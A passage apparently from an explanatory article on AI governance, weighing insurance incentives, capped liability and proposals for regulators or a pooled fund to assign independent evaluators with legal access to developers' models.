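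Insurers have a reason to want accurate reports, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer that has promised to pay at most $1 billion has little financial reason to find out whether an accident would cost $10 billion or $10 trillion. Koivula and Tlaie also doubt that insurance can easily cover risks that could affect the whole world at once, and they think it could work only if developers had clear legal liability.

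A regulator or the pooled fund could assign evaluators, so that developers no longer choose their own. There are too few evaluators for a pure lottery, but the regulator or fund could pick from those with the right skills and keep them in place for several years. It would have to answer to someone other than the minister of the day, or pressure from politicians might replace pressure from developers. Brundage and his co-authors prefer private auditors under public supervision partly because this spreads power over AI oversight among several institutions. Brundage runs an institute that promotes outside audits, but the treatment of the American centre lends some support to the concern about political pressure.

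Assigning evaluators to developers would also require giving the evaluators a legal right of access to the developers' models. Without that right, a developer could still refuse to show its models to the evaluator it was assigned.
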